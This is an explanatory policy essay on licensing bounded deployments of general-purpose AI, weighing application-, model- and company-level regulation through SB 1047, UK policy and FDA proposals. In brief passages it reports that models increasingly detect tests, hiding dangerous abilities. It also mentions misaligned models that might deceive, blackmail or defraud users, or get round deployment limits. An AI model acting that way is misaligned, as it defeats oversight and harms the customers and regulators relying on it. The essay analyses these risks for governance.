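# Licensing bounded deployments of general-purpose AI models

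## What a licence for a bounded deployment is

A deployment licence is an official permission to run an AI model in one declared context, which the applicant must obtain before the system goes into use. The applicant states who will use the system, for what purpose, in what setting, and with which tools and permissions. The applicant also states limits on what the system can do or affect in that context and supplies evidence that they hold. Limits supported by such evidence are called bounds.

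Licensing bounded deployments matters most for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, including ones their developers never planned for. Some proposals would forbid any AI system whose developer cannot demonstrate its limits. A developer can hardly do that for a general-purpose model as a whole. Licensing deployments one at a time applies the same requirement to each deployment, which is narrower than the whole model.

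### Model, system and deployment

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about refills. The assistant runs on a general-purpose model that the chain rents from an AI company. The model consists of an architecture and its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run it. At the same time, a law firm may be using the same model to draft contracts, and a bank may be using it to fix code.

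The pharmacy's system is the model plus what the chain has added to it: standing instructions to discuss only refills, a filter that blocks advice on doses, a connection to the order database and a chat window. The deployment is the use of that system by the chain's customers on the chain's website. If the chain gave the same system to its pharmacists to use behind the counter, that would be another deployment, with different users and risks. The order database is an affordance, meaning something in the system's surroundings that it can use to act. A permission is an authorization to use an affordance in a given way. For example, the assistant may look up an order but may not change a prescription.

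*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between model and system. It reviews the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, which often left the distinction unclear. Two of its cases show why regulators need it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted them rather than the underlying model, because the components around the model had caused it to produce the obscene output. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, though the data may well have stayed in the model. The Italian remedy changed the system but not the model, and any rule that applies only to deployments has the same weakness.

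### Permission before, payment after

If the pharmacy's assistant tells a customer to double a dose and the customer falls ill, the customer can sue under liability law, and a court may order the chain or the AI company to pay. But liability law doesn't require the chain to get permission before it switches the assistant on. A licensing law would, and running the assistant without permission would be a breach even if no one were harmed.

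*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes this kind of licensing as approval regulation, in which a government clears a product for development, production and marketing, and uses American aircraft certification and drug approval as templates for AI. The paper considers requiring approval for training, for release of the weights and for access through a programming interface. These approvals all apply to the model as a whole, whereas a deployment licence comes later and applies to a particular organisation's use of the model for a particular purpose.

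Liability has considerable advantages. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that advance rules cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use, and that lawyers should pay more attention to who compensates victims afterwards. This argument also counts against deployment licences, since a regulator who approves the pharmacy's assistant will fail to foresee some harms.

But payment afterwards works worse as the harm gets larger. Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full, and according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) this can be true of large firms as well as individuals. A company that could never pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to spend money on preventing one. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*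 (2025) reports that roughly half of the compensation reaches victims and the rest goes on lawyers and administration, whereas an estimated 85% reaches victims under the American vaccine injury scheme. Liability may be enough on its own for harm on the pharmacy's scale, but the argument for requiring permission in advance is strongest where the damage would be too large to pay for or to undo.

### The bounds requirement in *A Narrow Path*

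ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, wants developers to be allowed to build an AI system only if they can demonstrate its limits. Its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, for at least 20 years. One of its conditions is that there should be no "unbounded" AIs.

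ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that nobody should develop or deploy an AI system that has no safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. ControlAI defines it more narrowly, as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". The prohibition would apply even to models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, the threshold at which the brief would require a training licence. A regulator could respond to a breach by withdrawing licences, deleting the system or prosecuting the developer.

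Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, explained the reasoning in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024). Engineers can calculate how many cars a planned bridge will carry before it collapses, and people expect similar calculations for aeroplanes and nuclear power plants. AI developers begin a training run without knowing what the finished model will be able to do, and they keep discovering abilities after testing it, sometimes a year later. Miotti wants developers to be able to state before deployment that, under given conditions, the system "will be able to do this, but not that".

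Some systems already pass, and one of Miotti's examples is an image classifier that looks for cancer. Its developer trained it only on pictures of cancer, and it takes in images and outputs text, so the developer can be fairly confident that it will not hack other computers, run code or improve itself. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is far more powerful, but Miotti thinks its developer can still estimate its limits very confidently because it outputs only protein structures.

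Even for narrow systems, part of the bound lies in the model and part in what people have connected to it. One reason the classifier cannot hack other computers is the data it was trained on. Another, Miotti notes, is that its developer has not connected it to anything that executes code. He adds a similar condition about giving AlphaFold tools.

### Why a general-purpose model struggles with the test

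The developer of a general-purpose model can seldom give either kind of reason for the model alone, because the training data covers most subjects people write about and customers decide much of what the model connects to.

That leaves testing, which can show that a model has a dangerous ability but is poor at showing that it lacks one. When a test fails to draw out the ability, the testers may have asked badly, or a later tool may succeed where they did not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, record that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before deployment. *Frontier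 AI Regulation* (2023) calls the difficulty of ruling out dangerous abilities the unexpected capabilities problem, and concludes that safeguards may have to work against abilities that nobody has found yet.

Miotti thinks that developers could bound general systems in principle, although none has done so and he expects it to be very hard for full superintelligence. He was responding to Gus Docker, the host of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, who had suggested that "unbounded" might just be another word for general. Under Miotti's method, for each dangerous or illegal ability, such as helping with biological weapons or with classified information about nuclear weapons, the developer would demonstrate that the system will not provide it.

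Miotti leaves the means to the developers. Better techniques for reading a model's internal workings might be enough, as might a guarantee that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked any out from the rest of the data. It would be hard to guarantee that the model had not worked any out, and a model with no chemistry would not be much use to a pharmacy. The method also covers only the abilities on the list, so it does little to guard against unexpected ones.

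### Bounding the deployment instead

The alternative is to leave the model general and require bounds on each deployment. The pharmacy chain would have to prove that the assistant on its website cannot run code, reach anything except the order database, or alter a prescription, but not that the model is unable to write malicious code.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives example wording for capability bounds and deployment bounds. A capability bound, in its strongest form, is the claim that the system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. A deployment bound is the weaker claim that, although the system is capable of serious harm, restrictions keep it from using those capabilities. The paper's example of a deployment bound includes two further premises: nobody will modify the system so that it can use the capabilities, and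 nobody will steal the weights.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests fits neither description well. The paper groups refusal with the intrinsic limits, yet a model that refuses may still have the ability. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* points out that people can generally remove such safety measures once a developer has openly released the weights. ControlAI's wording has the same ambiguity. Miotti's bridge and AlphaFold examples are about what a thing is able to do, but an argument that an AI "won't use" a capability is compatible with its having the capability, so a regulator who read the brief literally could accept a deployment bound.

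*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence of this kind and formally defines the deployment it covers by six elements: the model (M); the data for its training and operation (D); the set of actions open to it (A); the arrangements for human involvement (H); the technical controls, including shutdown (C); and the intended use (U). If the pharmacy chain lets its assistant alter prescriptions, A changes and the result is a different deployment, even though M is the same.

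The regulator would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. By default, it would approve the deployment only if every score reached the threshold for that country and field, so a high score for control could not make up for a low one for auditability. Saparning defines risk and third-party effects as amounts of harm, so the regulator would have to invert those two scales for a higher score to mean a safer system. Saparning compares the resulting certificate to an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. The comparison is weaker than it seems because aviation authorities also certify the design of each type of aircraft, which is closer to approving the model.

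ControlAI's brief also includes an application licence for developers who build on a licensed model. The regulator would automatically approve any application that added no significant capability, so most of the scrutiny would fall on the model. AI companies already control access customer by customer. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses the term "per-deployment licensing" for platforms that admit only identified customers on documented terms, and rates the practice as deployable now. The seller decides who gets access on those platforms, whereas a deployment licence in the sense used here would give that decision to a public authority.

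A separate question is how strong the evidence for a bound must be. *Keep The Future Human* would accept even quite general systems if guarantees limit what they can do on their own, and it defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it. A read-only connection to a database might come close to that standard, but a filter that has to recognise every possible way of asking for dosing advice probably would not.

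What the model can do still matters when its deployment is bounded. Mateusz argues in *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, that the capabilities of the whole arrangement determine its effects, and that tools can enlarge those capabilities while monitoring can shrink them. But the restrictions hold only if the model is too weak, in the relevant respects, to get round them. That is easy to believe of a refill assistant with one read-only connection, but much harder to establish for an agent that writes and runs its own code on a company's servers. An applicant for a deployment licence does not have to attempt the hopeless task of proving everything a general model cannot do, but must still prove that the model cannot get round that deployment's limits.

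Even sound limits cover only the declared deployment, and the main objections to the approach start there. People who intend harm will not declare it, and they may be able to carry it out through a licensed service or with their own copy of the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the licensed system's restrictions. The developer can also use the model internally, before or without releasing it, where no customer's licence applies.

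## Whether to license the application, the model or the company

A deployment licence is a form of use-based regulation, in which rules apply because of what people use an AI system for. Governments could instead use model-based regulation, in which rules apply because of a property of the model, such as the amount of computation used to train it. They could also use entity-based regulation, in which rules apply because of a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research. The choice determines who needs permission. For the refill assistant, that could be the pharmacy chain, the AI company each time it trains a powerful model, or the AI company for its work as a whole.

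The case for regulating applications rests on four premises, though few of its advocates give all of them:

1. The safety of AI depends on the context in which people use it, so a regulator cannot judge it by examining a model.
2. Rules on models weigh most heavily on small developers and so protect large ones from competition.
3. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, and American speech law may protect the act of publishing them.
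4. People at the point of use, or the regulators who watch them, can see the risks and do something about them.

Advocates tend to leave the fourth premise unstated, and it is the weakest.

### Motors and phishing emails

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, compares a model to an electric motor in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and nobody can tell whether the blender is safe by inspecting the motor. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be much use. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, for a US Senate forum in 2023, applies the comparison to size. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run machinery in a bioweapons lab. He concludes that horsepower and the computation behind a model are both poor measures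 of risk.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue along the same lines in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees, so the only way a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails is to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences on the recipient's side, in email scanners and blocklists of malicious addresses. They would also require whoever hosts a model to monitor accounts for misuse, since hundreds of queries reveal more about a customer than one does.

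Phishing is a weaker argument for licensing applications than it seems. A model asked to write a marketing email can't tell whether the link in it leads to a malicious site, but a company licensed to run a marketing assistant can't tell either, and a criminal who signs up as a customer will get his email. The harm depends on who wants the email and why. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking users, for example by verifying which institution they belong to, because adversaries can easily fake the context in a written request. A deployment licence could require such checks, but one that only named the purpose as "marketing emails" would not stop the criminal.

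Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, and they allow exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they want models to refuse to produce it. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, then corrected themselves, because nothing available to the model shows whether the person in the picture agreed. They still think it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse to generate any nudes. So the model can be a sensible place to prevent harm even when the harm depends on context, provided that the legitimate uses lost have little value.

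Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the level of the model, while other interventions belong at the level of the system or the deployment. He thinks blanket statements that rule out either kind of intervention are unhelpful.

Biological weapons show how the balance can shift. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that information on making pathogens was already online and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. To be sure of not helping, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. By August 2025, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI could no longer rule out such help from their models. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, they responded by filtering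 outputs and protecting the model weights from theft. Filters sit outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor would want, but the developer has to guard the weights, because a pharmacy chain that rents access to the model cannot.

The motor comparison is also weak because a motor does nothing until an engineer builds it into something, whereas a general-purpose model behind a chat window can do thousands of jobs without further engineering. Ng's Senate statement classes a system as technology, rather than an application, while a company is testing it in its data centre and has not yet offered it to any end user. If the law drew the same distinction, a developer could run a very capable model internally for months without being subject to any application rule, unless its own engineers counted as end users.

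### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

Ng was attacking SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener that both sides now use as the standard example of model-based regulation. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, and a later amendment added the condition that the training computation had cost at least $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", which included mass casualties and damage above $500 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that they would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models under their control.

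Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called it a bare minimum. Bengio (2024) pointed out that the bill covered only the largest models and relied on developers to assess their own risks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted, so it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was working in a high-risk environment, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

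Newsom's complaint about small models supports regulating more models at least as strongly as it supports abandoning model regulation. (The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, flatly rejected the idea that Newsom really found the bill insufficiently comprehensive.) The complaint about context does support application rules, but such rules would serve the bill's purpose poorly. Someone planning mass casualties doesn't need a system deployed by a hospital or a power company. An ordinary chatbot might be enough, and a rule confined to high-risk environments wouldn't cover it.

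### What small developers would pay

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that rules on models would give large companies another advantage over startups, because a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a startup cannot. He notes that lawmakers never regulated the protocols underneath websites and email. They punished people who used them to break the law, just as they punish someone who attacks a person with a hammer and not the hammer's maker. Perault writes for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, so his employer has a stake in whether models are regulated. The programmer Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), similarly predicted that liability would leave only big businesses with well-funded legal teams able to create general-purpose tools.

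A rule on models with no threshold would probably harm startups, as critics fear. But SB 1047 had a threshold, and a startup that spent less than $100 million on computation for a training run would have had no obligations under it. The objection is stronger for startups that build on other people's models. If a large developer stops publishing weights because it fears liability for what strangers do with them, small companies lose a free model even though no rule applies to them.

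Rules on applications also affect small companies, and many more of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms that build the most advanced systems, whereas a rule on uses could reach every bank, insurer, clinic and employer that runs one. Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals 'binding' safety requirements* (2024) reports that startups seemed reassured by the British government's overall approach when it raised the prospect of binding requirements for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. This first reaction to a plan without details is weak evidence, but it doesn't fit Perault's argument.

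### Weights that nobody can recall

In IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, John deVadoss objected to regulating models because nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them, and because American speech law may protect their publication.

Regulators have reason to act early, because they can control a model's weights only before publication and nobody can recall them afterwards. A rule that applies only once someone has built a harmful application would take effect after copies have spread. Someone who removes the safety training from a copy at home is also unlikely to apply for a deployment licence.

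The point about speech is harder to assess. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court might not extend that reasoning to model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads. Rules for applications can also conflict with the First Amendment. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that federal courts have blocked laws in Hawaii and California against deceptive AI-generated election material because the laws were so broad that they could have deterred parody and satire. Both laws regulated a use of AI, and an approval requirement for an assistant that discusses politics might face the same challenge. A requirement for a refill assistant seems much safer.

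### What can anyone see at the point of use?

Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can count the end uses of a model like the one behind ChatGPT. He said the same model will work in health care today and in space exploration tomorrow, so regulating its uses one by one would be a losing game of whac-a-mole (evidence published by openparliament.ca). He wanted rules on the model for the most extreme risks, because those risks come from the model, and rules on applications for other risks. He thought the two approaches went well together.

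Harris's point is a serious problem for a law that lists dangerous uses, since any use missing from the list is lawful. Under a deployment licence, by contrast, a use is unlawful until somebody has declared it and the regulator has approved it, so the regulator need not foresee every use. But the regulator must process every application, and a model with countless uses could produce a very long queue.

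Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-founded the software company Databricks, takes the argument about foresight further in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). He argues that advance testing would have to anticipate every task, tool and context a system will meet, including tools that do not exist yet. He would keep testing as a baseline but put most of the effort into continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in use. Obligations would grow with a system's impact and autonomy.

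This objection applies more strongly to certifying a model for every use than to licensing a declared deployment. A tool invented after approval would change the declared context, so the old licence would not cover it. The objection still partly applies within the declared context, because customers can type anything. Stoica's comparison with human beings also supports licensing more than his title suggests. Nobody goes to prison for being able to commit a crime, but people do need a licence to drive or practise medicine, which are two of his own examples of well-regulated activities.

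Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a different problem. Some of the most worrying risks come from misalignment, in which a model deceives people or pursues goals its developer did not intend. If these traits arise, they are likely to arise during training, and people who use the model later will have little ability to detect them. It also makes little sense to give customers the job of controlling an advanced system that might blackmail or defraud them.

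A deployment licence can partly protect against a deceptive model, because limiting what the model can do limits the damage even if nobody detects the deception. If a prescription refill assistant has only a read-only connection to one database, a deceptive model can still lie to customers, but it cannot alter a prescription. This protection depends on the model being unable to get round its limits, and it does not apply during training.

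### Too many uses, too few models

Ball had worried about the breadth of use rules before he wrote with Ramakrishnan. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, he responded to the economist Samuel Hammond, who had observed that rules based on use often cover far more than rules on the technology. Ball agreed, but said he favoured rules on conduct rather than use, so that fraud is treated the same whatever tool is used. His example of a use rule was the EU's ban on AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, which has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Anyone could point a phone at a colleague and ask GPT-4o, then OpenAI's new model, how the colleague felt. People may lawfully make the same guess from a face, so Ball saw no reason to forbid software from making it.

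Much of the support for "regulating use" is support for regulating conduct. Perault wants governments to enforce existing laws against fraud and discrimination after someone has broken them, and says that most cases need no new law. Ng's position is less clear. In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, he praises a federal ban on fake product reviews, which is a conduct rule, but he also wants government to make sure that medical devices are safe, and American regulators approve many of those before sale. People who favour regulating applications may therefore still oppose requiring a licence before each deployment.

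Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of heavy use rules is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments wherever a system made decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking and health care, or to opportunities such as jobs. The bill defined a decision as anything that could materially affect access or terms, so it also covered the small choices leading up to a final one. Lawmakers in at least a dozen states have proposed the same basic framework.

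A social media algorithm chooses who sees a job advertisement, so on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading of the bill, an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before posting one, and perhaps before asking a chatbot to help draft the job description. They give a small business as their example. By their own account, the bill exempted small businesses that used AI, but a larger employer would have faced the problem they describe. They expect such rules to discourage companies from adopting AI at all, or to move every decision about it up to senior management, even though new general-purpose technologies usually pay off when many people experiment with them.

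A deployment licence is a heavier burden than the paperwork HB 1709 required, because it makes deployment depend on permission. Requiring a licence for every use of a general-purpose model would therefore create a worse version of the Texas problem. A government needs a rule about which deployments are serious enough to license, and that rule has to be much narrower than "any decision with a material impact".

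Model rules can also miss what they were meant to catch. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which could beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it almost certain that o1-mini would have fallen outside the bill. These models also perform better when they have longer to think, which a threshold based on training does not take into account. A company could run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold, and the group might be more dangerous than one large model.

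The threshold is also difficult to define. Developers now use models to generate training data, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count that computation. Training runs fail and restart from a saved copy, and it is unclear whether to count the lost work. If a model above the threshold produces a more efficient design, its successor might need too little computation to reach the threshold. States could answer these questions differently. A fixed threshold would also cover too many models over time, as computation gets cheaper and ordinary models cross it.

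A regulator could try to avoid these problems by triggering regulation when a model has a dangerous trait, such as a tendency to deceive. But then a company would come under the rules only if it looked for deception and found it, so it could avoid them by not looking.

### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's size to decide whether to regulate it. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work towards models with broad, human-like abilities counts. The figure is illustrative, and they leave open whether the law should count only spending on computation.

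They compare AI companies to banks. A drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky, so American law regulates banks largely as institutions. AI services resemble banking in this respect because the developer keeps running and changing them after release. This is a problem for deployment licences, which approve products one by one. The pharmacy's assistant could stay strictly within its declared context while the AI company changed the underlying model or lost control of its own network.

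Company-level rules can cover things that are neither a model nor a use. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a training method that a foreign government steals, an employee who sabotages safety systems, and a developer that uses a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. Another example is a dangerous combination of two models, where one acts skilfully on its own but has no secret knowledge about pathogens, and a weaker one has that knowledge. A regulator would also no longer need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Instead, companies over the threshold could regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they had found.

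The paper leaves open what else those companies would have to do. The possibilities range from disclosure, to having a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to supervision as close as that of nuclear power plants, which need an operating licence for each site. Only the strict end of that range amounts to licensing the company.

The trigger still depends on definitions, because someone must decide which research counts towards the billion, and that requires a view about which models have broad abilities. Companies might also split their spending between subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, since banking and labour law already have tests for businesses under common control, and with so few companies involved, evasion would be easy to notice. They are more concerned that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far below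 the threshold. In that case, they think the largest developers would still need special rules, but they admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else.

### Britain's return to general-purpose models

The UK initially focused on how AI is used. Its 2023 white paper set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields, and did not create a regulator for models. In February 2024, the government's response to the consultation on that paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, still called the approach "context-based". According to Baker McKenzie's *Government confirms principles-based approach to regulating AI* (2024), ministers continued to think this approach was more effective for the large majority of AI systems.

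The UK government had chosen to regulate uses of AI, but it made an exception for highly capable general-purpose systems. Its consultation response acknowledged that these systems challenged the approach because they cut across the responsibilities of different regulators, as Computer Weekly reported. Mondaq's *UK Government Response to AI Regulation Consultation* explains that a system with so many possible uses does not clearly belong to any one regulator, so significant risks might go unaddressed. Any binding requirements would have applied only to the very small number of organisations able to build such systems, according to Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*. The government was therefore considering something close to entity-based regulation for the most capable developers.

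The British government did not go on to legislate. Ministers argued that early rules could miss the real risks, become outdated quickly and hold back innovation. The government changed later in 2024, but more than two years after its predecessor had described the gap, there was still no law to fill it. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, contained no AI bill, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) noted. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) found AI measures spread among reforms of particular sectors instead.

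Deployment licences would raise the same problem of deciding which regulator is responsible, though less severely. The medicines regulator could presumably license the refill assistant. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a harder case, in which a health chatbot answers questions about both insurance and medical care and could face conflicting duties from two agencies. A declared context at least shows which regulators are involved, and a law could then name one of them to lead.

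### Which risks each target reaches

Application rules work best where the harm happens in a known setting and can be measured. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a regulator can set a maximum error rate for a diagnostic tool and check the tool's real results against it. They add that agencies for medicines, road safety and employment already have much of the necessary authority. Rules on developers are less targeted, but they can catch a flaw before hundreds of applications inherit it.

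| Risk | Rules on the application | Rules on the model | Rules on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors or unfair decisions in a known setting | Strong: the regulator can measure them there | Only flaws that applications inherit | Indirect |
| Misuse of ordinary abilities, such as phishing | Partial, if the operator checks its users | Weak: the model lacks the context | Partial, through monitoring of accounts |
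| Misuse of dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons | Only in services that hold a licence | Strong, if the trigger catches the model | Strong for large developers |
| Deception or misalignment that arises in training | Can limit the damage but not find the cause | Possible, but tests are unreliable | Possible, including during training |
| Theft of weights or training methods | None | Can protect weights, but not training methods | Both, at large developers |
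| The developer's own use | Only if the law counts it as a deployment | Partial: misses the company's other systems and staff | Strong for large developers |
| Dangerous models from small developers | Only if they apply for a licence | Only if the threshold is low enough | None below the spending threshold |

Legal definitions can leave gaps whether a government licenses the application, the model or the company. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act defines these incidents only for AI systems, not for the models inside them.

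A licence for the pharmacy's assistant therefore deals with wrong answers and excessive permissions, but does little about what happens inside the AI company. A spending trigger would cover the company if it is large. Small developers with dangerous models are the hardest to cover. A low threshold would catch some of them, but it would also bring many harmless models under regulation and would not affect weights that are already public. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider strict limits on who may possess powerful models, but warn that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, which would help regardless of who built the model.

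## Writing the declaration: purpose, users, tools and permissions

A regulator who licenses a deployment approves a description of it, so the applicant has to write one specific enough to show what the licence does not cover. Regulators of medical devices and automated vehicles already work from such descriptions, and the EU's AI Act relies on them. The three regimes differ in what happens when someone departs from the description.

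### Intended use, operational design domain and intended purpose

A company that sells a medical device in the United States must state its intended use, meaning what the device is for and usually which patients it is for, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the device for that use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through a route for moderate-risk devices called 510(k). On this route, the maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market in intended use, technology and test results. A maker who widens the intended use may therefore have no device to compare with. The statement restricts doctors much less than makers, because American doctors may lawfully use a device for a purpose the FDA never reviewed, which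 is called off-label use.

The equivalent for an automated vehicle is its operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself, such as road layout, speed limits and weather. A manufacturer deploying driverless cars in California must both identify the domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains why safety engineers insist on knowing where a system will be used. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its makers need to limit the force it can use. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Engineers can also try to assess a component without knowing where it will be used, but McDermid, Jia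 and Habli have found this difficult. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit in several arrangements, and covering them all was more complex than analysing a single design. A general-purpose model can be used in far more ways than a motor can be fitted.

The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use for which the provider intends it, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Because advertisements count, a provider cannot market a product for screening job applicants and describe it in the manual as something else. The intended purpose largely determines which duties apply. Software that screens job applicants, for example, is generally high-risk under the Act, unlike software that sorts holiday photographs. A customer who repurposes an ordinary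 system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

Limits on what a model is used for are harder to enforce than limits on where and in what weather a self-driving car operates. The car can check its position on a map and detect heavy rain, but a model that summarises a patient's notes cannot detect whether the doctor wants the summary for the family physician or for a lawyer. An applicant should therefore state as many limits as possible in terms that a machine or an inspector can check, such as which accounts can log in, which databases the system can reach and where its output goes. The applicant should still state the purpose, because without it nobody can judge whether the system needs a particular connection.

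### The FDA's position on general language models

The FDA set out its current thinking on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance or policy, and leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches discussed. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

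The FDA's approach is close to licensing deployments. The agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software cleared. The device maker would have to evaluate the finished product, as configured for real use, rather than the underlying model. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a file of confidential information about it, which device makers could refer to with the developer's permission. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that such a file would not authorise the model for any use in a device.

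The FDA would place each function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving information, through steering someone towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. The other measures the harm from relying on a wrong output. Advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department ranks high on harm and advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, although both only give information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer that tells someone what to do would not lower its place on the grid. An applicant for a deployment licence could use the same two measures, and a regulator would have the same reason to judge what a function does rather than how its output is worded.

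General models also make the intended use harder to write. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists the FDA's reasons, including open-ended inputs, several subtasks in one product and outputs that vary. The FDA also concedes that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for its usual method of testing a representative sample, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency suggests testing directly whether a device stays within its scope when users try to trick it or when a long conversation drifts, and a device that refuses too much would also do badly on such tests.

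Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI. The Congressional Research Service found no sign of one, and MedTech Dive reported after the August paper that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics says the FDA cleared one, UpDoc, in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol underneath, with a clinician supervising, so the disagreement may be about what counts as a generative AI device. Either way, the design is useful to applicants because a fixed protocol's limits are much easier to state than a language model's.

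### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

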